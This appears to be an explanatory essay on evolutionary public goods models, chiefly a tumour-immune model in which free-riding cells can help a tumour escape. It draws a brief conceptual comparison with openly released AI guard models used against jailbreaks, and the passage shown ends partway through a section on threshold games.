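# Can free-riding on a shared defence help a group resist a common adversary? Evolutionary models and openly released AI jailbreak defences

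## What are shared defences, free-riders and common adversaries?

A public good takes resources to make and benefits everyone in reach, whether or not they helped to make it. Examples include street lamps and siderophores, which are iron-gathering molecules that some bacteria release and any neighbouring cell with the right receptor can take up. Free-riders use the good without helping to produce it. Economists and biologists usually expect them to weaken their group, because they keep the resources that contributors give up and so gain an advantage over them, and the supply of the good shrinks as free-riders become more numerous.

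Some evolutionary models give a different result when the group also has an enemy. *Cheater-altruist synergy in public goods games* (Morsky and Vural, 2018) models a tumour whose cells share a growth-promoting substance while immune cells attack them. At certain starting sizes, the immune system held back a tumour made up only of contributors or only of free-riders, but a mixed tumour of the same size escaped and grew. This is puzzling because free-riders add nothing to the shared supply. The defence of AI models against misuse involves similar roles. Some organisations build and publish defences, others use those defences without building any, and the same attackers threaten them all.

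A good deal of evidence supports the usual expectation. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, describe the standard test for bacteria. An experimenter grows two strains, genetically identical except that one makes the public good, first apart and then together. The contributors should do better when the strains are apart, because the free-riders have no public good to use. The free-riders should grow faster when the strains are mixed, because both benefit from the good but only the contributors spend resources making it. The mixed culture as a whole should also grow more slowly than contributors on their own. Researchers have run such experiments on several species, in liquid cultures, biofilms and infections, and most of the results match these predictions.

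Free-riders can also hurt their own side in a fight. West and Griffin report that when researchers introduced free-riders into infections of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in rats, the rats' death rate fell by 50%. In the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, the same species gradually loses its siderophores, apparently because free-riders outcompete the contributors, and the surviving cells fall back on a private way of getting iron that seems to be less efficient. By contrast, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that their yeast cultures grew largest when contributors and free-riders were both present. No enemy was attacking the yeast, however, so the experiment didn't test whether free-riders can help a group resist one.

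Biologists call a contributor an altruist, a cooperator or a producer, and a free-rider a cheat or a cheater. These terms imply no moral judgement, but they can mislead even specialists. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* describes one such case, again in yeast. About 99% of the sugar that a contributor frees diffuses away before the cell can import it, so biologists labelled the enzyme that frees it a public good and expected free-riders to drive the contributors out. In the laboratory the two types coexisted, largely because the 1% that contributors keep gives them an advantage when they are rare. The labels also describe roles, and one party can have several. Meadows (2010) remarks in *The Upside of Slackers* that a person who slacks in one setting may be a contributing member of society in another. The same applies to a company that borrows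 one safety tool and publishes a different one.

### The linear public goods game

*Public Goods Games in Disease Evolution and Spread* (Morison, Fic and colleagues, 2025) reviews a simple model that game theorists use to study the conflict between individual and group. Each of N players either pays an amount c into a common pot or pays nothing. The pot is then multiplied by r, which is larger than 1 but smaller than N, and split equally among all N players. If n players contributed, each free-rider receives rcn/N, while each contributor is left with rcn/N − c after subtracting their payment.

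In a game with four players, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 2, the pot grows from 4 to 8 if everyone contributes. Each player gets 2 back and is 1 better off. If one player contributes nothing, the pot grows from 3 to 6 and everyone gets 1.5. The three contributors are then each 0.5 better off, while the free-rider is 1.5 better off.

| Contributors among the four | Each contributor's gain | Each free-rider's gain | Gain of the whole group |
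|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A player who stops contributing saves 1 and loses only 0.5, their own share of the doubled contribution, so they come out 0.5 ahead whatever the others do. But each of the other three also loses 0.5, so the group as a whole loses 1. If all four stop contributing, they gain nothing, although each could have gained 1. This tragedy of the commons arises because r is above 1, so contributing benefits the group, but below N, so each contributor gets back less than they put in.

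Cells do not reason, so in the evolutionary version of the game the payoffs stand for growth rates, and a type that grows faster becomes more common. This makes the contributors' position worse, because their success depends on how fast they grow relative to their neighbours. If the multiplier were 5, a contributor would get back 1.25 for every 1 contributed, and would end up with less by stopping. But within any mixed group the free-riders would still be exactly 1 ahead of the contributors and would still outgrow them. West and Griffin make the same point about bacteria, where the problem remains even when a cell benefits from the good it makes.

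The game is linear because every contributor adds the same amount to the pot. The average gain per player is (r − 1)cp, where p is the contributor share, the fraction of the group that contributes. In the four-player example this equals p, so each free-rider who replaces a contributor lowers the average, from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5 and so on.

### What a common adversary changes

A common adversary is an outside force that harms both contributors and free-riders, such as an immune system attacking a tumour, an antibiotic in a colony of bacteria, or people trying to misuse AI models. In the tumour model, the immune cells do not distinguish between the two types, and their numbers respond only to the total number of tumour cells. The game alone shows which type does best within the group. Adding an adversary also makes it possible to study whether the group survives, and the type that does best within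 the group may not be the one that best helps the group survive.

If an adversary takes 0.8 from each of the four players every round, a group of four contributors still grows, because each member gains 1. A group with one free-rider shrinks, because its members gain only 0.75 on average. After the adversary takes its 0.8, the free-rider is still 0.7 ahead while each contributor is 0.3 behind, so free-riding spreads and the average gain falls further.

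In a linear game, then, a common adversary does not make free-riding useful to the group. Morsky and Vural found the same in their model. When the benefit rose in proportion to the contributor share, replacing contributors with free-riders always slowed the tumour's growth. The mixed tumour did better only when the benefit saturated, rising by smaller and smaller steps as the contributor share grew, and even then only for some values of cost and benefit. An earlier version of the work, *Cheater-altruist synergy in immunopathogenic ecological public goods games* (Morsky and Vural, 2017), models infecting microbes instead of tumour cells and reaches the same result. In both versions, free-riders eventually displace contributors, so any help they give has to come before then.

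Group size matters in this kind of contest, and free-riders add to it. Morsky and Vural suggest reading their model as containing two public goods: the growth substance, which only contributors make, and the size of the tumour, to which every cell adds. On that reading, free-riders are "quasi-cooperative" because they use the first good without contributing to it but do contribute to the second. This idea applies only to adversaries that larger numbers can overwhelm, and not all adversaries can be overwhelmed that way.

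Herd immunity is a more familiar shared defence. When enough people are immune, a disease cannot keep circulating, so those who never had the vaccine are safe too. Morison and colleagues treat this as a public good because it is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from benefiting, and non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's protection doesn't reduce anyone else's. Immune people are the contributors, and susceptible people are the free-riders. The protection depends on the share of immune people reaching a threshold, typically around 90%, though it varies by disease. Past the threshold, one more vaccination adds little to other people's safety, and the temptation to skip it grows.

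### Jailbreaks, safeguards and open release

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that produces text, code or images in response to a user's input, called a prompt. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers adjusted during training. A deployer is an organisation that offers a model to users, whether it built the model itself or uses someone else's.

Developers train their AI models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to comply anyway. The attacker is often an ordinary user typing into the same text box as everyone else, and need not break into a computer.

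A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from assisting misuse. Examples include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. Deployers often combine several safeguards, hoping one will catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers had made safeguards harder to bypass but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

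Guard models are a kind of safeguard that is especially easy to share. A guard model is a separate AI classifier that checks the inputs or outputs of a main model. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, a 2023 model that sorted prompts and responses according to a list of risks. If the guard finds that a prompt or response breaks the deployer's safety policy, the deployer can block it. Because the guard is separate from the main model, one organisation's guard can protect another's chatbot.

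Open release means publishing a defence so that anyone can use and inspect it. A developer can publish the method, code, training data and weights, or only some of these. The developer cannot take back weights once they are published. Bengio and colleagues point out that people who have downloaded a model can keep, copy and alter it, and that its developer cannot make them install later corrections. They are writing about AI models in general, but this applies to guard models too, so an old copy of one can stay in use long after its developer has found a flaw.

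A published defence looks much like a public good. Somebody has to pay for the research, training data and computing time, and afterwards anyone can have the result. In October 2025 OpenAI released two guard models under a licence "allowing anyone to use, modify, and deploy them freely" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, a post about the same release, uses the phrase "a permanent shared resource". Software is in one respect a purer case than the pot in the four-player game, because the players had to divide the pot, whereas every deployer that downloads a guard model gets all of it. A deployer avoids the cost of making the guard but still has to pay to run it and fit it to its own product.

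In the AI case, the adversary can also use the shared good, which is often not true in the biological examples. A virus gains nothing from herd immunity, and the immune cells in the tumour model gain nothing from the substance that the tumour cells share. But a person looking for a jailbreak can download a published guard model on the same terms as any deployer and study it. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They note that the access that lets honest developers adapt a model also lets malicious users remove its safeguards, and that such users may be able to learn from an open model where similar closed ones are weak. A defence that loses only a little of its value in this way is still a public good, but if the loss is large, publication may help attackers more than deployers. The size of the loss is an empirical question.

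In the simplest game, free-riding never helps a group against a common adversary. The first question is what conditions make it helpful, and the second is whether openly released jailbreak defences meet those conditions. Deployers that contributed nothing to these defences can use them, and attackers can study them.

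## How can free-riders help a population overcome its enemy?

In Morsky and Vural's tumour model, free-riders can help the tumour by speeding up its growth, which can determine whether it escapes the immune system.

### The tumour and the immune system

Morsky and Vural give vascular endothelial growth factor as an example of a growth substance that tumour cells share. This signal makes the body grow new blood vessels, which bring oxygen and nutrients to every cell nearby. Morison and colleagues list other candidates, including substances that disable immune cells.

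The model follows three numbers, each counted in millions of cells. A is the number of contributors, F is the number of free-riders, and E is the number of effector cells, the immune cells that kill tumour cells. The size of the tumour is X = A + F, and the contributor share is p = A/X. In the basic version of the model, the three numbers change over time like this:

dA/dt = A × [(β + g(p) − c)(1 − X/M) − E]

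dF/dt = F × [(β + g(p))(1 − X/M) − E]

dE/dt = σ + E × [ρX/(η + X) − μX − δ]

The first two equations describe the tumour. Without any public good, every tumour cell would grow at a basal rate β. The public good adds a benefit g(p), which depends on the contributor share rather than the number of contributors because all the cells divide the good equally. Contributing lowers a cell's growth rate by the cost c. The factor (1 − X/M) slows growth as the tumour fills the available space, and growth stops at the carrying capacity M. Effector cells kill contributors and free-riders at the same rate, E.

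The third equation describes the immune response. Effector cells arrive at a steady rate σ, whether or not there is a tumour, and die naturally at a rate δ. A tumour attracts more of them at a rate ρX/(η + X), which rises with the size of the tumour but never exceeds ρ. The tumour also disables some of the effector cells that attack it, at a rate μX, which has no upper limit.

Morsky and Vural took this immune part of their model from *Nonlinear Dynamics of Immunogenic Tumors* (Kuznetsov, Makalkin and colleagues, 1994), which fitted it to measurements of a lymphoma growing in the spleens of mice. The values below include those from that paper. One unit of time in the model is about nine days.

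| Symbol | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.636 | Growth rate without the public good |
| α | 1.3088 | Sets the size of the public good's benefit |
| K | 0.5 | Sets how soon the benefit levels off |
| c | 0.818 | Cost to a contributor |
| M | 500 | Carrying capacity, in millions of cells |
| σ | 0.1181 | Steady arrival of effector cells |
| δ | 0.3743 | Natural death rate of effector cells |
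| ρ | 1.131 | Upper limit of recruitment |
| η | 20.19 | Tumour size, in millions, at which recruitment is half of ρ |
| μ | 0.00311 | Rate at which tumour cells disable effector cells |

Morsky and Vural write the carrying capacity as K and the levelling-off constant as Kα. They added α, K and c themselves and did not base the values on measurements.

### Why a large tumour can escape

Without a tumour, the arrival and death of effector cells balance at σ/δ, or about 316,000 cells. That many effector cells kill at a rate of 0.316, far below the tumour's basal growth rate of 1.636, so a few tumour cells can always start to multiply. As the tumour grows, recruitment of effector cells levels off, while their disablement keeps rising in proportion to the tumour's size. With the values from the mice, and ignoring the steady arrival of new effector cells, the effector population grows while the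 tumour has between about 11 million and 212 million cells. Above 212 million, the tumour disables effector cells so fast that recruitment no longer makes up for the losses.

A tumour can therefore settle in either of two states. For a tumour of only free-riders, the equations give a suppressed state of about 8 million cells, which the immune system controls but does not eliminate, and a malignant state of about 447 million cells, which it cannot control.

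Which outcome occurs depends on the starting numbers of effector and tumour cells. On a chart with effector cells along the bottom and tumour cells up the side, each point is a possible state of the body, and the equations trace a path from it. Paths that start below a curve called the separatrix end at the suppressed tumour, and those that start above it end at the malignant one. Kuznetsov and colleagues estimated that in a mouse with half a million effector cells the boundary lies at about 150 million tumour cells, and they suggested checking this by injecting mice with more or fewer tumour cells than that.

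The boundary is lower for a faster-growing tumour, because effector cells take weeks to build up and the tumour can grow large enough to exhaust them before there are enough to stop it. Free-riders can matter even if the advantage they give is brief. Once the tumour is well past the boundary, it stays malignant after the contributors have gone, because the malignant state is stable for free-riders alone.

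Whether this boundary exists depends heavily on μ, the rate at which tumour cells disable effector cells. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that the malignant state disappears if μ falls below 0.002633, only about 15% less than their estimate. Above 0.005014, they found that some very small tumours escape because they provoke too weak a response, while somewhat larger ones do not. They could not measure μ directly and described their estimates as preliminary. The advantage of size in Morsky and Vural's model therefore holds in only part of μ's plausible range.

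Data from patients give this part of the model some support. In *Can the Kuznetsov Model Replicate and Predict Cancer Growth in Humans?*, El Wajeh, Jung and colleagues (2022) fitted a modified version to tumour measurements from 210 people in trials of treatments for lung and bladder cancer. The mean R² was 0.784, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When they left out each patient's last two measurements and used the model to predict them, the mean fell to 0.419. They estimated seven quantities separately for each patient, often from not many more than seven measurements, and for some patients widely different values fitted about equally well. Such a fit is therefore weak evidence that the equations describe the real mechanism. The study also had no information about which tumour cells made a public good, so it cannot show whether free-riders help a tumour.

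### When free-riders raise the growth rate

In Morsky and Vural's model, the mix of cells affects the tumour's size only through the average growth rate, r(p). Every cell receives the benefit g(p), and a fraction p of the cells pay the cost c, so

r(p) = β + g(p) − cp

Free-riders can help the tumour grow only if this average is higher for some mixture of free-riders and contributors than for contributors alone. That depends on the shape of g(p), and Morsky and Vural tried two shapes.

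With a linear benefit, g(p) = αp, the average growth rate is β + (α − c)p. If α is larger than c, this rate rises with p up to p = 1, so the tumour grows fastest when every cell contributes, as in the four-player game.

With a saturating benefit, g(p) = αp/(K + p). This is the Monod form, which the biologist Jacques Monod used to describe how the growth of microbes depends on a scarce nutrient. More nutrient helps a great deal when there is little of it and hardly at all when there is plenty. Here the contributor share takes the place of the nutrient. The benefit reaches half of α when p equals K, so a small K means that a few contributors already supply most of the benefit. The average growth rate is now

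r(p) = β + αp/(K + p) − cp

To find the share at which growth is fastest, compare what a small increase in p adds with what it costs. The benefit rises at a rate of αK/(K + p)², which shrinks as p grows, while the cost rises at the constant rate c. Growth peaks where the two are equal:

αK/(K + p)² = c, so p = √(αK/c) − K

With Morsky and Vural's values, αK/c is 0.8. The tumour therefore grows fastest when the share of contributors is √0.8 − 0.5, or about 0.39, with roughly six cells in ten free-riding.

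| Contributor share p | Saturating benefit to each cell | Average cost per cell | Average growth, saturating benefit | Average growth, linear benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 1.77 | 1.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.87 | 1.76 |
| 0.394 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.89 | 1.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.72 | 2.10 |
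| 1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.69 | 2.13 |

In a tumour made up only of contributors, the public good adds 0.87 to each cell's growth, but making it takes away 0.82, so the tumour grows barely faster than one that makes no public good. When nearly all cells contribute (p near 1), increasing p raises the benefit at a rate of only 0.29, while the growth lost to making the good rises at a rate of 0.82. Replacing some contributors with free-riders therefore increases average growth. With just 5% free-riders, it rises from 1.69 to 1.72, and with these values, any contributor share between about 3% and 100% gives faster average growth than contributors alone.

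Without crowding or an immune response, a tumour made up only of contributors would double in size about every 3.7 days. One with the best mix of contributors and free-riders would double about every 3.3 days.

In the table, growth with the saturating benefit peaks at 0.39 because the benefit curve bends, not because the benefit is smaller. When every cell contributes, the saturating benefit is 0.87 per cell and the linear benefit is 1.31. But a linear benefit that rose only to 0.87 would still exceed the cost of 0.82, so growth would still be fastest when every cell contributes.

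The mix of free-riders and contributors that gives the tumour its highest average growth rate is bad for the contributors. At that mix, free-riders grow at a rate of 2.21 and contributors at 1.40, which is lower than the 1.64 contributors would have if no cell made the good. The high average comes from the free-riders and cannot last, because they keep outgrowing the contributors and their share rises past the best level.

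Two conditions follow from the algebra. First, contributing has to be worthwhile for the tumour as a whole, so the benefit when every cell contributes, α/(1 + K), must exceed c. Second, the benefit must have levelled off enough by then that the last contributors add less than c, which requires αK/(1 + K)² to be less than c. With the table's values of α and K, both conditions hold when c is between 0.29 and 0.87. Below that range, the tumour grows fastest with contributors alone. Above it, contributors alone grow more slowly than free-riders alone, although a smaller share of contributors can still speed up growth.

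Real benefits may not follow the Monod curve. According to Morison and colleagues, researchers often model the benefit of growth factors as sigmoidal, or S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. With an S-shaped benefit, free-riders could still help a tumour in which nearly every cell contributes, because whether they help there depends only on how flat the top of the curve is. If only a few cells contributed, they would achieve much less than in Morsky and Vural's model, so too many free-riders would do more harm.

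### From faster growth to escape

Faster growth helps only if it gets the tumour across the boundary in time. Adding the equations for contributors and free-riders gives the growth of the tumour as a whole:

dX/dt = X × [r(p)(1 − X/M) − E]

At any given size and number of effector cells, a tumour with a higher r(p) grows faster. Morsky and Vural found that this holds for three ways of modelling crowding. In the basic version, r/K selection, crowding slows both types in proportion to their growth rates. In weak selection, it subtracts the same amount, X/M, from the growth rate of each type. In interspecific competition, the two types compete for the same resources, and the type that grows faster leaves less room for the other.

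They then mapped which starting tumours escaped, for each growth model and each shape of benefit. The smallest tumour that could escape was a mixture in all three growth models when the benefit saturated, and in none of them when the benefit was linear. To compare tumours of equal size, they drew a line across each map at 40 million cells, or at 10 million for weak selection.

Solving the basic equations step by step for tumours of 40 million cells shows that the outcome is close. Each tumour in the table below starts with 316,000 effector cells, their resting level, and the benefit saturates in every case.

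| Starting tumour | Days to reach 180 million cells | Effector cells by then | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riders only | 19 | 800,000 | Peaks near 200 million, then shrinks |
| Contributors only | 17 | 750,000 | Peaks near 220 million, then shrinks |
| 70% contributors, 30% free-riders | 14 | 660,000 | Passes 300 million and keeps growing |

The mixed tumour gains only a few days, but it meets fewer effector cells when it is nearly large enough to start exhausting them. The other two tumours nearly escape but fail. Free-riders change the outcome only for tumours that start near the boundary between failure and escape, because much smaller tumours would fail and much larger ones would escape whatever their mix.

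These races begin with a large tumour and an immune system that has not yet responded to it. Morsky and Vural's threshold simulations also start with effector cells at the resting level, and they acknowledge that this describes a tumour that has so far evaded an immune response. They also suggest that the immune system could hold a tumour started by contributors in check until a free-riding mutant appears and lets it escape, but their threshold simulations do not test this. A suppressed tumour faces about 1.6 million effector cells, five times the resting level, so a mutant that arose there would need to overcome a much stronger defence.

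### How the result changes with cost and benefit

To find out how general the effect is, Morsky and Vural compared tumours made up only of contributors with tumours that started with 5% free-riders. They found the smallest starting size from which each kind of tumour became malignant, for many combinations of α, K and c and for each of the three growth models. The free-riders were helping if tumours with them could become malignant from a smaller starting size.

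Even a 5% starting share of free-riders matters, because that share grows. Without crowding, free-riders would make up about 21% of the tumour after 18 days, and the average growth rate would rise from 1.72 to 1.79 over that time. This growth is also why the best starting mix differs from the best mix at any one moment. In further simulations with α between 1.5 and 2.25, a small proportion of free-riders sharply reduced the size needed to escape, but adding more raised it again, because a tumour that starts with many free-riders soon has too few contributors.

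The public good's potential benefit, α, has the most complicated effect. When α was large and c was small, free-riders did not help and sometimes harmed the tumour, because the good took little to produce and a large amount of it was worth having. When α was very large, the mix of producers and free-riders hardly mattered, since even a tiny tumour could overcome the immune system. Between these extremes, where free-riders did help, they helped less as α rose. Consistent with this, the formula's best share of producers rises from 0.39 at Morsky and Vural's value of α to 0.67 at 2.25, and reaches 1 at about 3.7. Above that value, free-riders can only slow the tumour down.

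Morsky and Vural's 2017 version, on infecting microbes, reported that a larger α mostly strengthened the help from free-riders, unlike the 2018 version. The 2017 version measured that help as the difference between the two starting sizes divided by the size of the population with free-riders, while the 2018 version used the difference itself. Both starting sizes fall as α rises, so the difference can shrink even as the percentage grows. The growth rates fit the 2018 description, since at the published values of K and c, the boost from 5% free-riders steadily shrinks as α rises.

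A smaller K made free-riders more helpful. When K is small, a few contributors supply nearly all the benefit, and the rest add cost but little benefit. A smaller K also reduced the harm in the parts of the range where free-riders did harm. If K were zero, the benefit would be the same for any share of contributors above zero.

The cost of contributing, c, has the most direct effect because free-riders avoid it. Halving c from 0.818 to 0.409 raises the best contributor share from 0.39 to 0.76. Growth would then be 2.11 at the best share and 2.10 with contributors alone, compared with 1.89 and 1.69 at the published cost. Free-riders would still help slightly, but few tumours would start close enough to the boundary for such a small difference to decide the outcome.

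Morsky and Vural say they chose α, K and c to display the effect strongly. Their values are also close to an edge of the range in which it occurs. With α and K fixed, contributors alone gain nothing from the good once c reaches 0.873, and the published cost is 0.818. Contributors alone are therefore weak competitors, because producing the good uses up about 94% of its benefit. The simulations show that free-riders can help a population against its enemy, by a mechanism that is easy to follow. They reveal little about how often real populations have the costs and benefits that the mechanism needs.

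The model also leaves out chance events and the arrangement of cells in space. Morsky and Vural note that clustering could help contributors survive, because more of the good would reach other contributors, but could also cancel the advantage of having free-riders.

### Size as a second public good

The equations partly support Morsky and Vural's view that the tumour's size is a second public good, to which free-riders contribute. Each tumour cell that disables an effector cell makes the rest of the tumour a little safer, and both free-riders and contributors do this. *Strategies for tumor elimination and control under immune evasion and chemotherapy resistance* (Mokari and Morsky, 2026) builds on the same immune equations and describes a related form of free-riding. Some cells in its model resist immune attack but grow more slowly as a result. They also reduce the number of available effector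 cells, and cells without that resistance benefit from the weakened immune response. Weakening the enemy can therefore be a public good with its own free-riders. *A two-phenotype model of immune evasion by cancer cells* (Bayer, Brown and Stañková, 2018) also distinguishes cells that protect only themselves from cells that suppress the immune system for the whole tumour. In its model, only tumours made up of a single type are stable.

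But a contributor adds one cell to a tumour's size, just as a free-rider does. Free-riders enlarge the tumour faster only because they multiply faster, which they do by using the growth substance without the burden of making it. If there are too few contributors, that advantage fades and the tumour's growth falls back towards the basal rate.

The average growth rate depends on how much of the substance the tumour makes and how much making it slows growth, regardless of which cells make it. A tumour of identical cells, each with 39% of a contributor's output and 39% of its growth penalty, would grow at 1.89, the same rate as the best mixture, without any free-riders.

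## Is it free-riding that helps, or only less over-production?

Free-riding may not be what helps the tumour if identical cells that each make 39% of a contributor's output can do as well as the best mixture of contributors and free-riders. Morsky and Vural's result could mean that a group does better when some members do not contribute, that it is better off with free-riders than without them, or that a mixture of contributors and free-riders beats a group in which everyone contributes moderately. These claims need different evidence, and the model does not support them equally.

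### Should every member contribute?

Suppose a group has X members and a contributor share of p, and one free-rider starts to contribute. The share rises by 1/X. Each member's benefit rises by about g′(p)/X, where g′(p) is the slope of the benefit curve at p, so the X members together gain g′(p). The new contributor pays c. The group as a whole gains from the switch only if

g′(p) > c

When the benefit saturates, its slope g′(p) is lowest at p = 1, where everyone contributes. Some free-riding therefore speeds up the group's growth whenever g′(1) is less than the cost of contributing, c. In the tumour model, g′(1) is 0.29 and c is 0.82, so the last contributor's cost is nearly three times the benefit it adds to the tumour.

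A tumour made up only of contributors over-provides, meaning that it makes more growth substance than is worth producing. Any reduction in output would help, whether each contributor made less or some stopped entirely. A free-riding mutant is one way to reduce output, and perhaps a likely one, since cells cannot coordinate a joint reduction.

How often real groups over-provide is a separate question. In *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, Archetti and Scheuring (2011) argue that benefits in biology normally level off as contributions increase. The effect of an enzyme, for example, usually saturates as its concentration rises. They knew of no linear public good outside experiments designed to have one. This makes levelling off plausible, but a group over-provides only if the benefits flatten so much that the last contributors give up more than they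 add for the group, and establishing that requires measuring both.

### Are free-riders better than nobody?

Replacing a contributor with a free-rider keeps the group the same size, but adding a free-rider makes it larger, so this claim needs a different comparison.

Ignoring crowding and the immune response, a free-rider added to a tumour in which nearly every cell contributes grows at a rate of 2.51, because it gets the full benefit of the growth substance without the burden of producing it. It also takes a share of that substance, which slows the other cells by 0.29 in total. The tumour's overall growth therefore rises by 2.22 for each free-rider added, compared with 1.69 for each contributor added.

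With a linear benefit, adding a free-rider raises the tumour's overall growth by 1.64, while adding a contributor raises it by 2.13. So even without saturation, adding a free-rider can be better for the tumour than adding nobody, though worse than adding a contributor.

The answer depends on whether larger numbers help against the enemy. A free-rider that joins a tumour gives the contributors nothing directly and leaves each of them with a little less of the growth substance. Only a weaker immune attack could make up for that loss. In the earlier example, a tumour of 28 million contributors and 12 million free-riders escaped. It was clearly better off with the free-riders than without them, because the 28 million contributors would have failed on their own, as even 40 million contributors did.

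But an extra cell can also strengthen the attack. Each tumour cell both attracts and disables effector cells, and in a small tumour the attraction is stronger. In the model's equations, the effector population grows fastest when the tumour has √(ρη/μ) − η cells, or about 65 million. Added cells, whether contributors or free-riders, speed up the immune response until the tumour reaches that size and slow it after that. This qualifies Morsky and Vural's suggestion that the tumour's size is a second public good, because the tumours of 40 million cells start in the range where added cells speed up the response. A larger starting size helps them mainly because they have less growing to do before effector cells begin to run out.

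Experiments give some support to the idea of strength in numbers. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite studies in which animals rejected medium doses of tumour cells, but large doses overcame their defences. Very small doses also grew in these studies, so being few can sometimes help too.

However, free-riders do not always make a tumour grow faster. Morison and colleagues describe work in which Marco Archetti, hoping to develop a treatment, engineered some cancer cells not to make a growth factor. The tumour population then multiplied more slowly. One would expect this if the cells had not been over-producing the factor, or if the engineered cells left too few producers.

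### Does a mixture beat moderate contribution by everyone?

Morsky and Vural tested this by comparing tumours of contributors and free-riders with tumours of a single "mixed type", whose cells all produce at the same intermediate level. For instance, a mixed type set to 70% grows at the average rate of a tumour with 70% contributors. Its rate stays the same, while the contributor share in a two-type tumour keeps falling. For each starting level, they found the smallest tumour that could overcome the immune system.

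The smallest of all was a mixed-type tumour with an intermediate level of production. This had to happen in the model because a mixed type set to 39% always grows at the highest possible average rate, while a tumour with two types can only pass through that rate. So when each kind of tumour is at its best, the one with two types does worse than the mixed-type one.

The comparison at other levels is less clear, because the paper describes it in two conflicting ways. Morsky and Vural write that two types do better when the level of altruism is low and the mixed type does better when it is high, but they then explain that the mixed type does better below the best share. Their equations support the explanation, which gives two types the advantage when production starts too high. A tumour that starts with 95% contributors moves towards the best share as free-riders spread, and so speeds up, while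 a mixed type set to 95% keeps over-producing. If the tumour starts with 20% contributors, the spread of free-riders moves it further from the best share.

The tie between a mixture and a mixed type at the same level also depends on the model's assumption that cost is proportional to output, so that a cell making 39% of the full output bears 39% of the full cost. If a cell had to bear a large fixed cost before it could make any of the good, a few full producers would have a lower total cost than many partial ones, and a mixture could win outright. If cost rose faster than output, the total would be lower when cells shared the work evenly.

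Mixtures also have an advantage when contributions come in whole units. *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation* (Stark, 2010) studies games in which a pair does best when only one partner contributes. In one such game, a contributor pays 1 to give its partner 3, but two contributors give each other only 1.5, because their help overlaps. If both contribute, each gains 0.5. If each contributes at random two-thirds of the time, the best they can do without coordinating, each gains 0.67 on average. If they take turns, each gains 1 on average. Fixed roles would produce the same total, but the free-rider would gain 3 and the contributor would lose 1.

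Even so, a player in this game always scores 1 more by refusing to contribute, whatever the partner does. Stark concludes that evolution will not settle on the mix that is best for the group unless something else, such as kinship between the players, maintains it. Morsky and Vural's mixed type has the same weakness. Making the good still slows its cells' growth, so a mutant that made none would outgrow them.

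### How long the advantage lasts

In the tumour model, contributors and free-riders cannot coexist permanently unless contributing carries no growth disadvantage. Effector cells kill both types at the same rate, so the attack does not reduce the difference in their growth rates. When one type's numbers are steady, the other's must therefore still be rising or falling.

The speed of the takeover is simplest to calculate under weak selection, where crowding slows both types by the same amount. Subtracting the contributors' growth rate from the free-riders' leaves only c, so the ratio of contributors to free-riders follows

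A/F = (A₀/F₀) × e^(−ct)

where A₀ and F₀ are the starting numbers. A tumour with 95% contributors starts at a ratio of 19. At the best share of 39%, the ratio is 0.65. The time between the two is ln(19/0.65)/0.818, or about 4.1 units, and at about 9.1 days a unit this comes to roughly 37 days. Morsky and Vural do not give this timetable, but it follows from their equations.

| Days from the start | Contributor share | Average growth rate before crowding and killing |
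|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1.72 |
| 18 | 79% | 1.79 |
| 37 | 39% | 1.89 |
| 56 | 11% | 1.78 |
| 70 | 3% | 1.69 |
| 90 | 0.6% | 1.65 |

By day 70, the tumour grows no faster than one made only of contributors, and after that it grows more slowly. The timing is the same in the version with interspecific competition. In the basic version, crowding shrinks the difference between the two types, so the takeover slows as the tumour fills its space.

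Seventy days is long enough for the contests in the model. The mixed tumour in the earlier example reached 180 million cells in 14 days, well before its free-riders became a burden. In a slower contest, the same free-riders could help at first and do harm later.

### Games in which the two types last together

A tumour cell's own output makes almost no difference to what it receives, because millions of other cells share that output. In a small group, one member's contribution can determine whether anyone gets the good, so contributing can leave that member better off.

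The simplest case is the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough. An animal that gives an alarm call protects the whole group, and a second call adds nothing. If nobody else will call, it is better to pay the cost c than to lose the benefit b. If somebody else will, it is better to stay silent. The two choices do equally well when the chance that nobody else volunteers, multiplied by b, equals c. Archetti and Scheuring give the resulting share of contributors in a group of N as

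x = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N − 1))

If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the share of contributors settles at 44% in groups of five and 11% in groups of twenty. If contributors become rarer than that, they do better than free-riders and their share recovers.

Other goods need several contributors. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* gives the example of defending a shared territory, which may require a minimum number of defenders. In the smallest such game, two out of three members must contribute. Suppose each member gains 10 if the group succeeds, and each contributor gives up 2 whether or not it does. Under the formula that Archetti and Scheuring report, the share of contributors settles at 89% if it starts above 11%. If it starts below 11%, contributors die out because they are too rarely grouped with another contributor.

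| How the group of three contributes | Average gain per member |
|---|---|
| Exactly two members contribute every time | 8.67 |
| Groups form at random, with the best share of contributors (97%) | 8.03 |
| Everyone contributes | 8.00 |
| Groups form at random, with the lasting share of contributors (89%) | 7.87 |

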